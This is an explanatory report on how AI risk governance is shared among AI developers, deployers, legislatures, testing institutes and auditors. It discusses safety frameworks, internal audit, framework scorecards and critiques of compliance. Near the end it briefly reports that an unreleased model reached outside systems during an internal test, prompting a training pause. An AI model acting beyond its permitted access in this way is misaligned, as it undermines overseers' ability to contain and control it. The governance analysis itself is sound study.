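# How responsibility for AI risk is divided among governments, companies and auditors

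## The parties and the work to be divided

AI risk governance is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, building safeguards, testing whether they hold, and responding when they fail. The harms range from a biased loan decision to large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Several parties share this work. Companies build the models and most of the safeguards, legislatures impose duties, public institutes and private auditors test some models and check some claims, and courts decide who pays when something goes wrong.

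The work is divided partly because governments would struggle to do it alone. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, judges that governments by themselves are unlikely to manage the risks of the most transformative AI in time. Private firms hold the frontier research, the technology changes faster than policy and regulation, and governments do not directly control most of the places where AI affects people. Companies cannot see all the risks either. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in applications of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), starts from the observation that no single actor sees all of a system's behaviour or risk.

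### Who the parties are

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Laws usually define frontier developers by the computing power they use and, where a law singles out "large" ones, by revenue. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work without having built the model, such as a hospital that buys software to sort X-rays or a bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, while the hospital knows which patients the software is used on and whether a radiologist can overrule it. *LAAF* accordingly makes the deployer answerable for its policies, its division of roles, its reviews and its power to override the system. Treating "the private sector" as one party hides this difference, and *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief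 from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists doing so among the flawed premises of current AI governance.

In government, legislatures write the statutes. In the United States these are Congress and the state legislatures, and the states have done most of the lawmaking aimed at frontier developers. Regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, are agencies with powers over a sector or a kind of conduct. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue a company on the public's behalf.

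Public testing institutes are a newer kind of body. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute employ technical staff to test advanced models. They do this largely under voluntary arrangements with developers, and neither institute can fine a company.

Private evaluators and auditors work outside both government and the developers. Evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models, and auditors check companies. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical standards that companies can follow and auditors can check against. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) links the growing industry that helps companies validate their compliance with AI rules to the first regulation of particular AI uses in the European Union and in US states.

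### Six jobs

One risk is that a model helps someone break into a power company's network. Somebody has to set limits on how much help of this kind is acceptable, and somebody has to build the controls, which include training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious use and restricting access. Somebody also has to produce information about how capable the model is and how often the controls fail. Somebody else should check that information, since whoever produced it may have made mistakes or slanted it. If the AI company breaches its duties, somebody has to penalise it, and if an attack causes a blackout, somebody has to compensate the people harmed.

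In the United States at the end of 2026 the jobs fall roughly as follows.

| | Set the limits | Build the controls | Produce information | Check it | Penalise failure | Compensate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Own thresholds | Model safeguards | Test results | Internal audit | User bans | If liable |
| Deployers | Own policies | Workplace procedures | Usage records | Internal review | Contract terms | If liable |
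| Legislatures | Statutes | None | Disclosure duties | Hearings | Fix fines | Liability rules |
| Regulators and attorneys general | Sector rules | None | Formal demands | Investigations | Fines, lawsuits | Some settlements |
| CAISI | Advice | Advice | Model tests | By agreement | None | None |
| Auditors and evaluators | None | Advice | Model tests | Mostly by invitation | None | None |
| Standards bodies | Voluntary norms | Guidance | Reporting norms | Audit criteria | None | None |

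A frontier developer chooses its own thresholds, builds the safeguards, runs most of the tests and has its own staff do the first checks. Outsiders also check, but mostly with the developer's permission, and state audit laws are only beginning to change that. Public officials are responsible for fines and lawsuits, but they usually depend on information that the company produced. The table has no separate row for courts, though they decide contested penalties and most disputed compensation claims.

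Cibralic and colleagues suggest that large buyers, investors and insurers take on more responsibility by writing safety criteria into purchasing, due diligence and assurance, so that a developer with poor risk management loses business. They ask frontier developers to keep a distinct risk function and a formal route for escalating problems. For small deployers they propose a smaller set of minimum measures: a named executive, an inventory of AI uses, a rough sorting of those uses by risk, and a way for a human to override consequential decisions. They base these proposals on a literature review, interviews with practitioners and five tabletop exercises. This evidence is a reasonable basis for judging what is feasible, but it doesn't show whether buyers will turn down a capable model because its developer manages risk poorly.

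Checking needs more careful vocabulary than the other jobs because people use "audit" for nearly all of it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example by giving it a hacking exercise and seeing how far it gets. An audit is an independent check of whether a company meets stated requirements and whether its claims are true. An auditor can sometimes do this without using the model, for example by checking whether the company ran the hacking exercise it promised in its safety framework (its written plan for severe risks) and reported the result honestly. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand information and have discretion over how to respond. A bank supervisor who is dissatisfied with what she finds, for example, can ask for more records, press for a change or open a formal case.

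In practice, "audit" is used more loosely. *Regulating Auditing Algorithms an Asian Solution*, from the European Corporate Governance Institute, applies the term to reviews of a company's governance, tests of an algorithm's outputs and inspections of its design, whether the company appointed the auditor or a regulator or researcher acted on their own initiative. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a stricter "criterion audit", in which an outsider assesses an organisation against set criteria, much as an accountant audits its books. Accountants have long-settled rules for what a correct balance sheet looks like, but at the time of the proposal, audits of AI for compliance had few or no agreed procedures or standards, so an AI auditor may first have to decide what counts as passing.

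### Regulator, intermediary, target

Most people picture regulation as two parties, one making rules and one obeying them. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, add a third. Their model has a regulator (R), a target whose conduct the regulator wants to change (T), and an intermediary (I) between them. Airline security, an example that Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, use for the same idea, makes it concrete:

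1. The government, as regulator, makes a rule about who may fly and gives airlines a part in applying it.
2. The airline, as intermediary, checks each passenger's identity, keeps records and refuses boarding where the rule requires it.
3. The passenger, as target, complies or stays on the ground, and the airline's records give the government a way to see whether the rule is working.

The government gets a check at every gate without posting an official there. In exchange it depends on the airline's diligence.

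An intermediary can assist the regulator, the target or both, according to *Introducing regulatory intermediaries*, the opening article of the volume that set out the model. A consultant who prepares a company for an inspection therefore fits the model, as does the inspector. The regulator need not be a state, since AAPSS (2017), the academy that published the volume, presents the model as applying to all forms of regulation. An industry association that sets a code for its members and hires a certifier would qualify. Because so many arrangements are possible, it matters a good deal who picks the intermediary, a policy lesson that *Enriching the RIT framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal) draws out. One danger is capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to check.

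Two proposals place very different kinds of firms between governments and AI companies. The first, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of them. The government would set the outcomes, and the private regulators would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them.

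Heim and colleagues focus instead on the firms that rent out computing power, which could secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. From billing data and basic hardware readings, a cloud company can probably tell a large training run from other work and measure how much computing it used. It would need access to the customer's code and data to tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Some developers also run their own data centres or have close ties to their cloud company, so the intermediary may be the same firm as the developer it oversees. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover in-house computing too, which would close the legal loophole but not remove the conflict of interest.

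The economic idea of information asymmetry, in which one party knows something important that another does not, helps explain the use of intermediaries such as auditors. Legislators, for example, know only what a developer chooses to publish about how its unreleased model behaved in testing. Heim and colleagues observe that oversight of frontier AI often relies on companies' reports about themselves, and that the incentive to obscure bad results is growing. An auditor can narrow the gap by examining what others cannot, on their behalf.

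The second is the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it, but the agent has its own interests and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. Shareholders and managers are the standard example. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) describes several tools that corporate governance gives principals. They can appoint and remove agents and reserve decisions for themselves. Independent directors help with monitoring, and agents face liability.

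A government that relies on a frontier developer to control its own models has weaker tools. It does not appoint the developer's head of safety and normally cannot remove them, and liability tends to be imposed after the damage is done. Hiring an auditor helps but adds a second agent on whom the government must rely. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a client who may want less candour than the public needs.

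### What governance documents assign to whom

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* classifies more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents as they stood on 23 March 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. For each document, the map records four roles: proposers, who draft it; targets, who must comply; enforcers, who oversee compliance; and monitors, who track whether the measures work.

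Governments proposed most of the documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found in an earlier version of the map that the documents gave nearly equal attention to developers and deployers as targets. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter summary of the April 2026 update by learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that oversight and enforcement usually went to governance bodies and that few documents deal specifically with frontier AI. On paper, then, responsibility is divided in the familiar way, with governments making and enforcing rules and companies following them.

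Many of these documents never took effect. The great majority are what the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes as hard law, meaning obligations that a court or authority could enforce. Only 43% of these hard-law documents are enacted, 46% are defunct, and the rest are still proposals. A defunct bill imposes no obligations, but it still shows how its sponsors wanted to divide the work.

The coding also deserves some caution because a language model did it. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how the team compared five models with six human reviewers on just six documents, then gave the whole archive to the best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is itself made by a frontier developer. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when governance-related language is present. This error would inflate the coverage of "governance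 failure", the most covered risk in CSET's early results. A systematic validation study was still under way in 2026. The documents are also mostly American, federal and in English, so their near-equal treatment of developers and deployers is evidence about how US lawmakers think, but weak evidence about lawmakers in the EU or China.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a study of 684 US federal documents from the AGORA archive, points out that the archive typically excludes general laws that happen to apply to AI. These include negligence law and ordinary consumer protection law, through which courts and regulators do much of the penalising of failure and compensating of harm. A count of AI-specific documents will therefore understate how much law covers these two functions.

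Hung and colleagues' main result is that the documents give finance and healthcare relatively little AI-specific attention, although 272 experts rated both sectors as highly vulnerable. The same caution applies here, because banks and hospitals already answer to regulators under older law. As the researchers acknowledge, limited coverage therefore does not show that either sector lacks adequate rules. It is harder to discount their finding that, for nearly every one of 24 types of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention the risk set out governance measures in any depth.

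### Where the technical capacity sits

Companies have most of the ability to build AI, though governments hold most of the formal authority. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry, five to collaborations between industry and academia, and one to academia. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

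The research group Epoch AI picks the "notable" models by its own judgement, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. A different selection would change the percentage, but it would be very unlikely to put universities back in the lead.

NYU CIC slightly oversimplifies the mismatch when it says that "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes". A credible fine changes what a company does, and governments can hire people who know how to test models, as the UK and US institutes have done. But a legislature that wants a safer model cannot build one itself and has to work through the firms that can.

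Those firms are also disclosing less about how they build their models. For several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Stanford HAI found no published figures for the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size of the training data or the length of training. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. An outsider who wants to check a safety claim about one of these models has to start with whatever information its developer agrees to share.

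## Risk management inside the company

A company's internal controls are the roles, procedures and checks it uses to keep risk within the limits it has accepted. For the most severe risks, its safety framework sets out what the company tests for, the thresholds at which it acts and who decides what happens next. OpenAI and Anthropic describe this process in more detail than most companies, so their processes are the easiest to follow.

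### The path to a release decision

Suppose again that a new model might help someone break into a power company's network. OpenAI must first decide whether this is a kind of risk it tracks closely. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability qualifies if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be new, beyond what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cyberattacks qualify, as do biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research.

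A regional blackout could fall short of that threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless calls the older document the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

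The *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for a model's capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI promises to then halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

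These thresholds describe what a model can do, but not how much risk the company is willing to accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company first state its risk tolerance, ideally as probability times severity per year. The company would then pair a proxy for the risk, such as a test score, with a proxy for how well its safeguards work. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks needs a particular grade of security to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%. Any two of the tolerance, the test score and the security grade determine the third. A company that wants to keep the same tolerance with weaker security therefore has to stop at a less capable model.

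In aviation, the regulator sets the risk tolerance, which in the US is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance for AI too, but they found no AI developer that had set a numerical one even for itself. They also concede that nobody yet has a good way to convert a test score into a probability of damage.

Staff then test the model. A poor result can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't bring out its full abilities. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated some models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were.

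OpenAI compiles the results into two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, reviews both. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the group assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. The company's top executives can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

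At Anthropic, by contrast, in-house experts draft a "Risk Report" and colleagues look for weaknesses in it, under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect some of the directors, receive the report only after those two have approved it.

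As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the claim that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already create. A stronger check is sensible here because any developer in a race can make that claim.

After release, the developer watches for misuse and investigates incidents. It may also check whether it followed its own rules. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, an outside review limited to procedure. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes includes the results of an early self-review from October 2024. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months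 to six so that staff would not have to rush. The same company therefore broke the rule, found the breach, judged how serious it was and rewrote the rule, though the longer interval may well have been an improvement.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies try to avoid this by giving risk-taking, advice and checking to different people. The usual scheme is the three lines model, which Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts to AI companies:

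- **The teams that own the risk.** At an AI company these are the research leads and product managers who build the models, and above them an executive such as the chief technology officer. They have to manage the risks that their own work creates.
- **The risk and compliance function.** Risk managers and lawyers supply expertise, draft procedures and challenge the teams that build the models. A chief risk officer usually leads the risk managers.
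- **Internal audit.** These auditors are employees, but they work independently of management and report to the board. They assess how well everyone else manages risk.

For the hacking risk, the research lead would have to make sure the model has safeguards. A risk manager would ask whether the tests were hard enough. An internal auditor would check whether the risk manager had asked and whether anyone had acted on the answer.

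The board of directors oversees the company's executives and can replace the chief executive, but its outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Many boards therefore delegate risk oversight to a smaller committee. US law requires listed companies to have an audit committee, and financial firms often have a risk committee as well. The directors receive an assessment of the risk from the chief risk officer, and the head of internal audit advises them on how reliable it is.

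In this scheme, a safety framework serves mainly as instructions for the people who build, test and approve models. It also gives internal auditors a definite standard to check against. It covers only a few severe risks, so it doesn't replace company-wide risk management. The jobs it creates also may not match the three lines. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, oversees the policy, approves release decisions and receives reports of violations. Campos and colleagues want the executive in charge of the risk process to stay out of risk decisions, so that deadlines don't influence the advice. Anthropic partly offsets this overlap by letting staff report violations to an executive outside the officer's chain of command instead, and by sending complaints about the officer to a board member as well.

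In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the three lines model, although the figure leaves out respondents who had never heard of it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured perceptions.

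Critics also point out that risk managers may see only what product teams choose to show them, and that when several people are in charge, nobody may feel responsible. Schuett accepts these weaknesses but thinks much depends on how a company implements the model. That's reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation.

### The case for internal audit

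Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal audit is the part of risk management that frontier developers most obviously lack. Here "internal audit" means a permanent team that reports directly to the board, not just any check that employees carry out.

One argument for internal audit is that some risk management will be worse than it looks. The people who test a model are often the people who built it and want to release it, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. Some companies also promise to pause if their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are fine. An internal auditor could sit in on these discussions, interview staff and read the documents.

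Internal audit would also give directors a source of information that doesn't pass through the executives they oversee. Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important information from them. Altman returned and several directors left. Schuett doesn't say that internal auditors would have prevented this, and the details remain disputed.

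An engineer who fears that a model is dangerous could take the concern to internal audit. The auditors would be independent of the engineer's manager, and the engineer would not have to send secrets outside the company.

One of the three limits Schuett acknowledges is that internal audit slows companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett expects internal auditors would have found flaws in some of the risk assessments, which could have delayed the release by more weeks or months. He argues that such delays can be in a company's interest, and cites the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is weak, because an auditor who checks safeguards against catastrophe would probably not have caught a factual error in a demo.

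Senior management can also capture internal audit by influencing auditors through informal channels, even if the auditors officially report to the board. Schuett proposes adding outside checks to counter this.

The third limit is that the benefits depend on the individual auditors. They have to be able to spot a bad test and willing to say so, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

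He concludes that the benefits outweigh these limits. His argument is most convincing on the board's need for information, since executives cannot credibly vouch for their own reports. It is weaker on finding flaws in technical tests, where the shortage of qualified people matters most.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses what to audit and how often. An auditor could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions. Checks on the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they go out of date fastest because users keep finding new ways around safeguards. Checks on decision-making are cheaper and last longer. The paper cites an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit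 could miss three releases in a row.

Auditors need sensitive technical information to do their job properly, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. An in-house team limits that exposure but may be less independent than an outside firm. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a compromise, where the company employs a head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. They also note that firms that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must now assign someone to provide this kind of assurance, though the firms can choose how.

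### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, since revised) gives the most detailed account of how much of this structure AI companies say they have. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

The 65 criteria come from the risk management scheme of Campos and colleagues. They fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment with sparse detail, 50% for a decent one with important gaps, and so on up to 100%. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of each one's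 importance, then gave the four groups equal weight. Anthropic's group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, for example, give it an overall score of 34%.

One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed every score for consistency. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, which covered twelve companies on 65 criteria. SaferAI is not entirely independent, because it developed the criteria and helped the Emirati company G42, which came third overall, write its framework. The researchers disclose the G42 connection.

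Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median was 18% overall and 20% for risk governance. The table shows the governance scores and three of the criteria they are based on.

| Company | Risk governance | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 25% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
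| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Cohere | 7% | 25% | 0% | 10% or less |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework falls under the company's general arrangements for independent internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only compliance with procedure. Board risk committees were nearly as rare as internal audit. OpenAI's committee has real formal power, since the board can reverse an executive decision. The Safety Advisory Group below it is weaker because OpenAI's leaders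 reserve the right to decide without it.

The companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They tend to write down who makes the decision but say much less about who can challenge it.

The median score of 20% reflects a deliberately demanding standard, which the researchers took from industries with decades of practice. A comparison with what other AI companies already promise is more useful. A company that adopted the best governance provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 75%. Doing the same for risk analysis would yield only 39%. The researchers suggest that good governance practices already exist but companies have not adopted them, while some methods of risk analysis may still need inventing. Promises can also be easier to keep for a company whose models are less capable,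 so the combined score doesn't prove that a frontier developer could keep all of them.

The study measures published commitments. The researchers read more than 100 pages of frameworks and left out other documents, such as the reports that companies publish with their models. A company that employs internal auditors can therefore score zero on internal audit if its framework doesn't mention it. Schuett noted in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit function, though usually not one concerned with AI's risks to society. Companies can also do less than they promise. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that it had promised. The scores also don't measure quality, since a company can earn credit for a clearly stated threshold that is far too high.

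The choice of documents also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% overall and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts safety research and other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

Within these limits, the study works well. It shows which roles and procedures each company has publicly committed to and lets readers compare companies on the same points. Anyone who thinks a score is unfair can check the passage it is based on. The method is also good at detecting changes in wording that a casual reader would miss.

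### What has changed since

Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both scored lower as a result. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils involved in governance, but its revised framework referred only to an unspecified "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified the changes, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies changed their practices or just published less about them.

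Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, too late to count in the scoring. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The new policy drops that unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

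The same rewrite introduced the regular Risk Reports, and an April update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of them and approve the reviewers. By the study's criteria, Anthropic would probably score lower on pausing and higher on oversight. Its internal audit score probably wouldn't rise, because it still promises an "internal review" without naming an independent team to do it.

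In August 2026, OpenAI was also strengthening its safeguards and preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test.

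That month OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Moving the work closer to the teams that build the models might improve it or weaken its independence. The reorganisation would not change OpenAI's score unless the company also changed the text of its framework.

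## Why the internal view is incomplete and what the external view adds

The internal view focuses on compliance systems within individual companies, and the twelve-company comparison by Stelling and colleagues is a thorough example. The external view examines how companies relate to governments and auditors. Its supporters accept that internal controls matter, but argue that even a perfect description of them would not show whether anyone is managing the risk well.

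No single scholar founded this argument. Assembled from several sources, it has five premises:

1. Somebody has to set the acceptable level of risk, and a company's procedures can't settle who that should be. Campos and colleagues would leave it to regulators acting through democratic processes. For now, developers decide implicitly when they choose how strong to make their safeguards.
2. Internal controls bind a company's leaders only as far as those leaders allow, unless someone outside can overrule them. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that every major approach to AI governance ties the job of governing to the entity that needs governing.
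3. Competitors' conduct changes what a company gains from being careful. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), one company's safety measures achieve less if other companies don't adopt comparable ones. Anthropic itself calls safety "a collective action problem".
4. Outsiders know mainly what the company tells them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, point out that neither regulators nor researchers can directly inspect how a company identifies and manages its AI risks.
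5. Harm often falls on people outside the firm, and more than one firm may contribute to it. In an example from Saeri and colleagues, a hospital uses an AI model to diagnose skin cancer, and the model is less accurate on darker skin. The hospital controls how it uses the model but not how the developer trained it.

Someone could describe one company's compliance system completely and still not know whether the risk is acceptable, who could stop a bad decision or who would suffer from it. Finding out requires studying the company's relations with others. This doesn't mean that outside control works better than internal control.

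Sawaf's claim is too broad, since courts and public testing institutes already operate outside the companies. The argument requires only the weaker claim that the company usually makes the final decision on a release.

### Who sets the limit

Governments have said they want to help set limits on AI risk. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interprets this as a sign that regulators were willing to challenge the limits companies had set for themselves. In January 2025, shortly before the French summit, the Future Society and its partners were still asking for concrete thresholds in a consultation report. The companies did produce thresholds, but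 *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* criticises them as ad hoc and poorly justified.

A company also has to decide what to compare its model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing reliance on "marginal risk", the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Developers choose different baselines.

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, 10% with the models already on the market and 11% with a new one. The attacker's chance with the new model is nine percentage points higher than without AI, but only one point higher than with existing models. If five more companies each add a point, each can call its own contribution small, even though the attacker's chance has risen to 16%. An auditor who checked only whether each company had followed its own method would find nothing wrong.

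### When a company's controls define compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues found that companies also influence the law, because their own compliance structures come to define what courts and regulators accept as compliance. They call this "legal endogeneity". Studies of compliance usually leave it out, treating the law as a fixed standard and examining whether a company meets it.

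*The endogeneity of legal regulation*, an early statement of the theory, uses the example of internal grievance procedures for employees who complain of discrimination. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. Professional advisers promoted the procedures as a solution, and employers adopted them to reduce costs and signal compliance. Courts then came to see the procedures as part of fair treatment, so employers had helped to set the standard by which judges assessed them.

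*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure, such as antidiscrimination policies and formal evaluations. A judge "deferred" to a structure if they treated it as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated, without seriously examining whether it worked.

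In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, for example, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy required her to report harassment to that same supervisor first and contained no promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem with the reporting rule but ruled for the employer, saying "any reasonable policy will do".

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to study who won. In the district courts, judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. With controls for the type of court, plaintiff and claim, the results imply that an unexamined structure helped employers almost as much as one the judge had examined and found adequate. An employee with an otherwise average 43% chance of winning at least something would have about a 20% chance if the judge deferred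 to one structure, and about a 19% chance if the judge examined it and found it adequate.

Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions can't rule this out. They doubt that it explains the whole pattern, partly because deference made the most difference among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The coding also can't show that every unexamined policy was bad, so the study is good evidence that judges often didn't check the policies but weaker evidence about how many cases they got wrong.

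Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power and when the judges had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's intent. A court also can't directly observe whether an AI developer took a severe risk seriously, so a safety committee could reassure a judge as a grievance procedure did, even if the developer ignored the committee. This remains a prediction, because laws on safety frameworks are too new for a comparable study. Outside control could fail in a similar way, because a regulator can be formally independent and still accept the industry's idea of good practice.

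### Auditing as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work those systems are supposed to control. An organisation can then satisfy its auditors by keeping good records. For example, an AI developer might show its auditors minutes of every safety meeting, even though the tests discussed in them were far too easy.

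Power later extended the criticism to risk management. A case study for REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, summarises his argument. Companies had to make their risk management auditable, which encouraged box-ticking, and risks that were easy to audit received more attention than complex ones. Focusing on individual firms also meant overlooking risks that came from the connections between them. The financial crisis made these weaknesses clearer.

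AI could create similar connections. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that if one or a few models become dominant, a subtle flaw could appear everywhere at once. AI agents trading in the same financial market could also set off a chain of failures. A compliance officer at any one firm could do a good job and still miss either problem.

Power's account explains how an audit can become empty, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. It also has critics within accounting. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, disputes the label while acknowledging its extraordinary success. For AI, Power's account is most useful as a reason to ask whether an auditor tested the safeguards or only read about them. Evidence on captured auditors in other industries raises the separate question of whether the auditor was free to report what they found.

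### A different object of study

The external view changes what researchers examine and what they are likely to recommend.

| | Internal view | External view |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One company's roles, tests and procedures | Relations among companies, governments and auditors |
| Typical question | Did the company follow its framework? | Who could have stopped the release, and what did they know? |
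| Data | Company documents, staff interviews | Laws, court rulings, disclosures from many companies |
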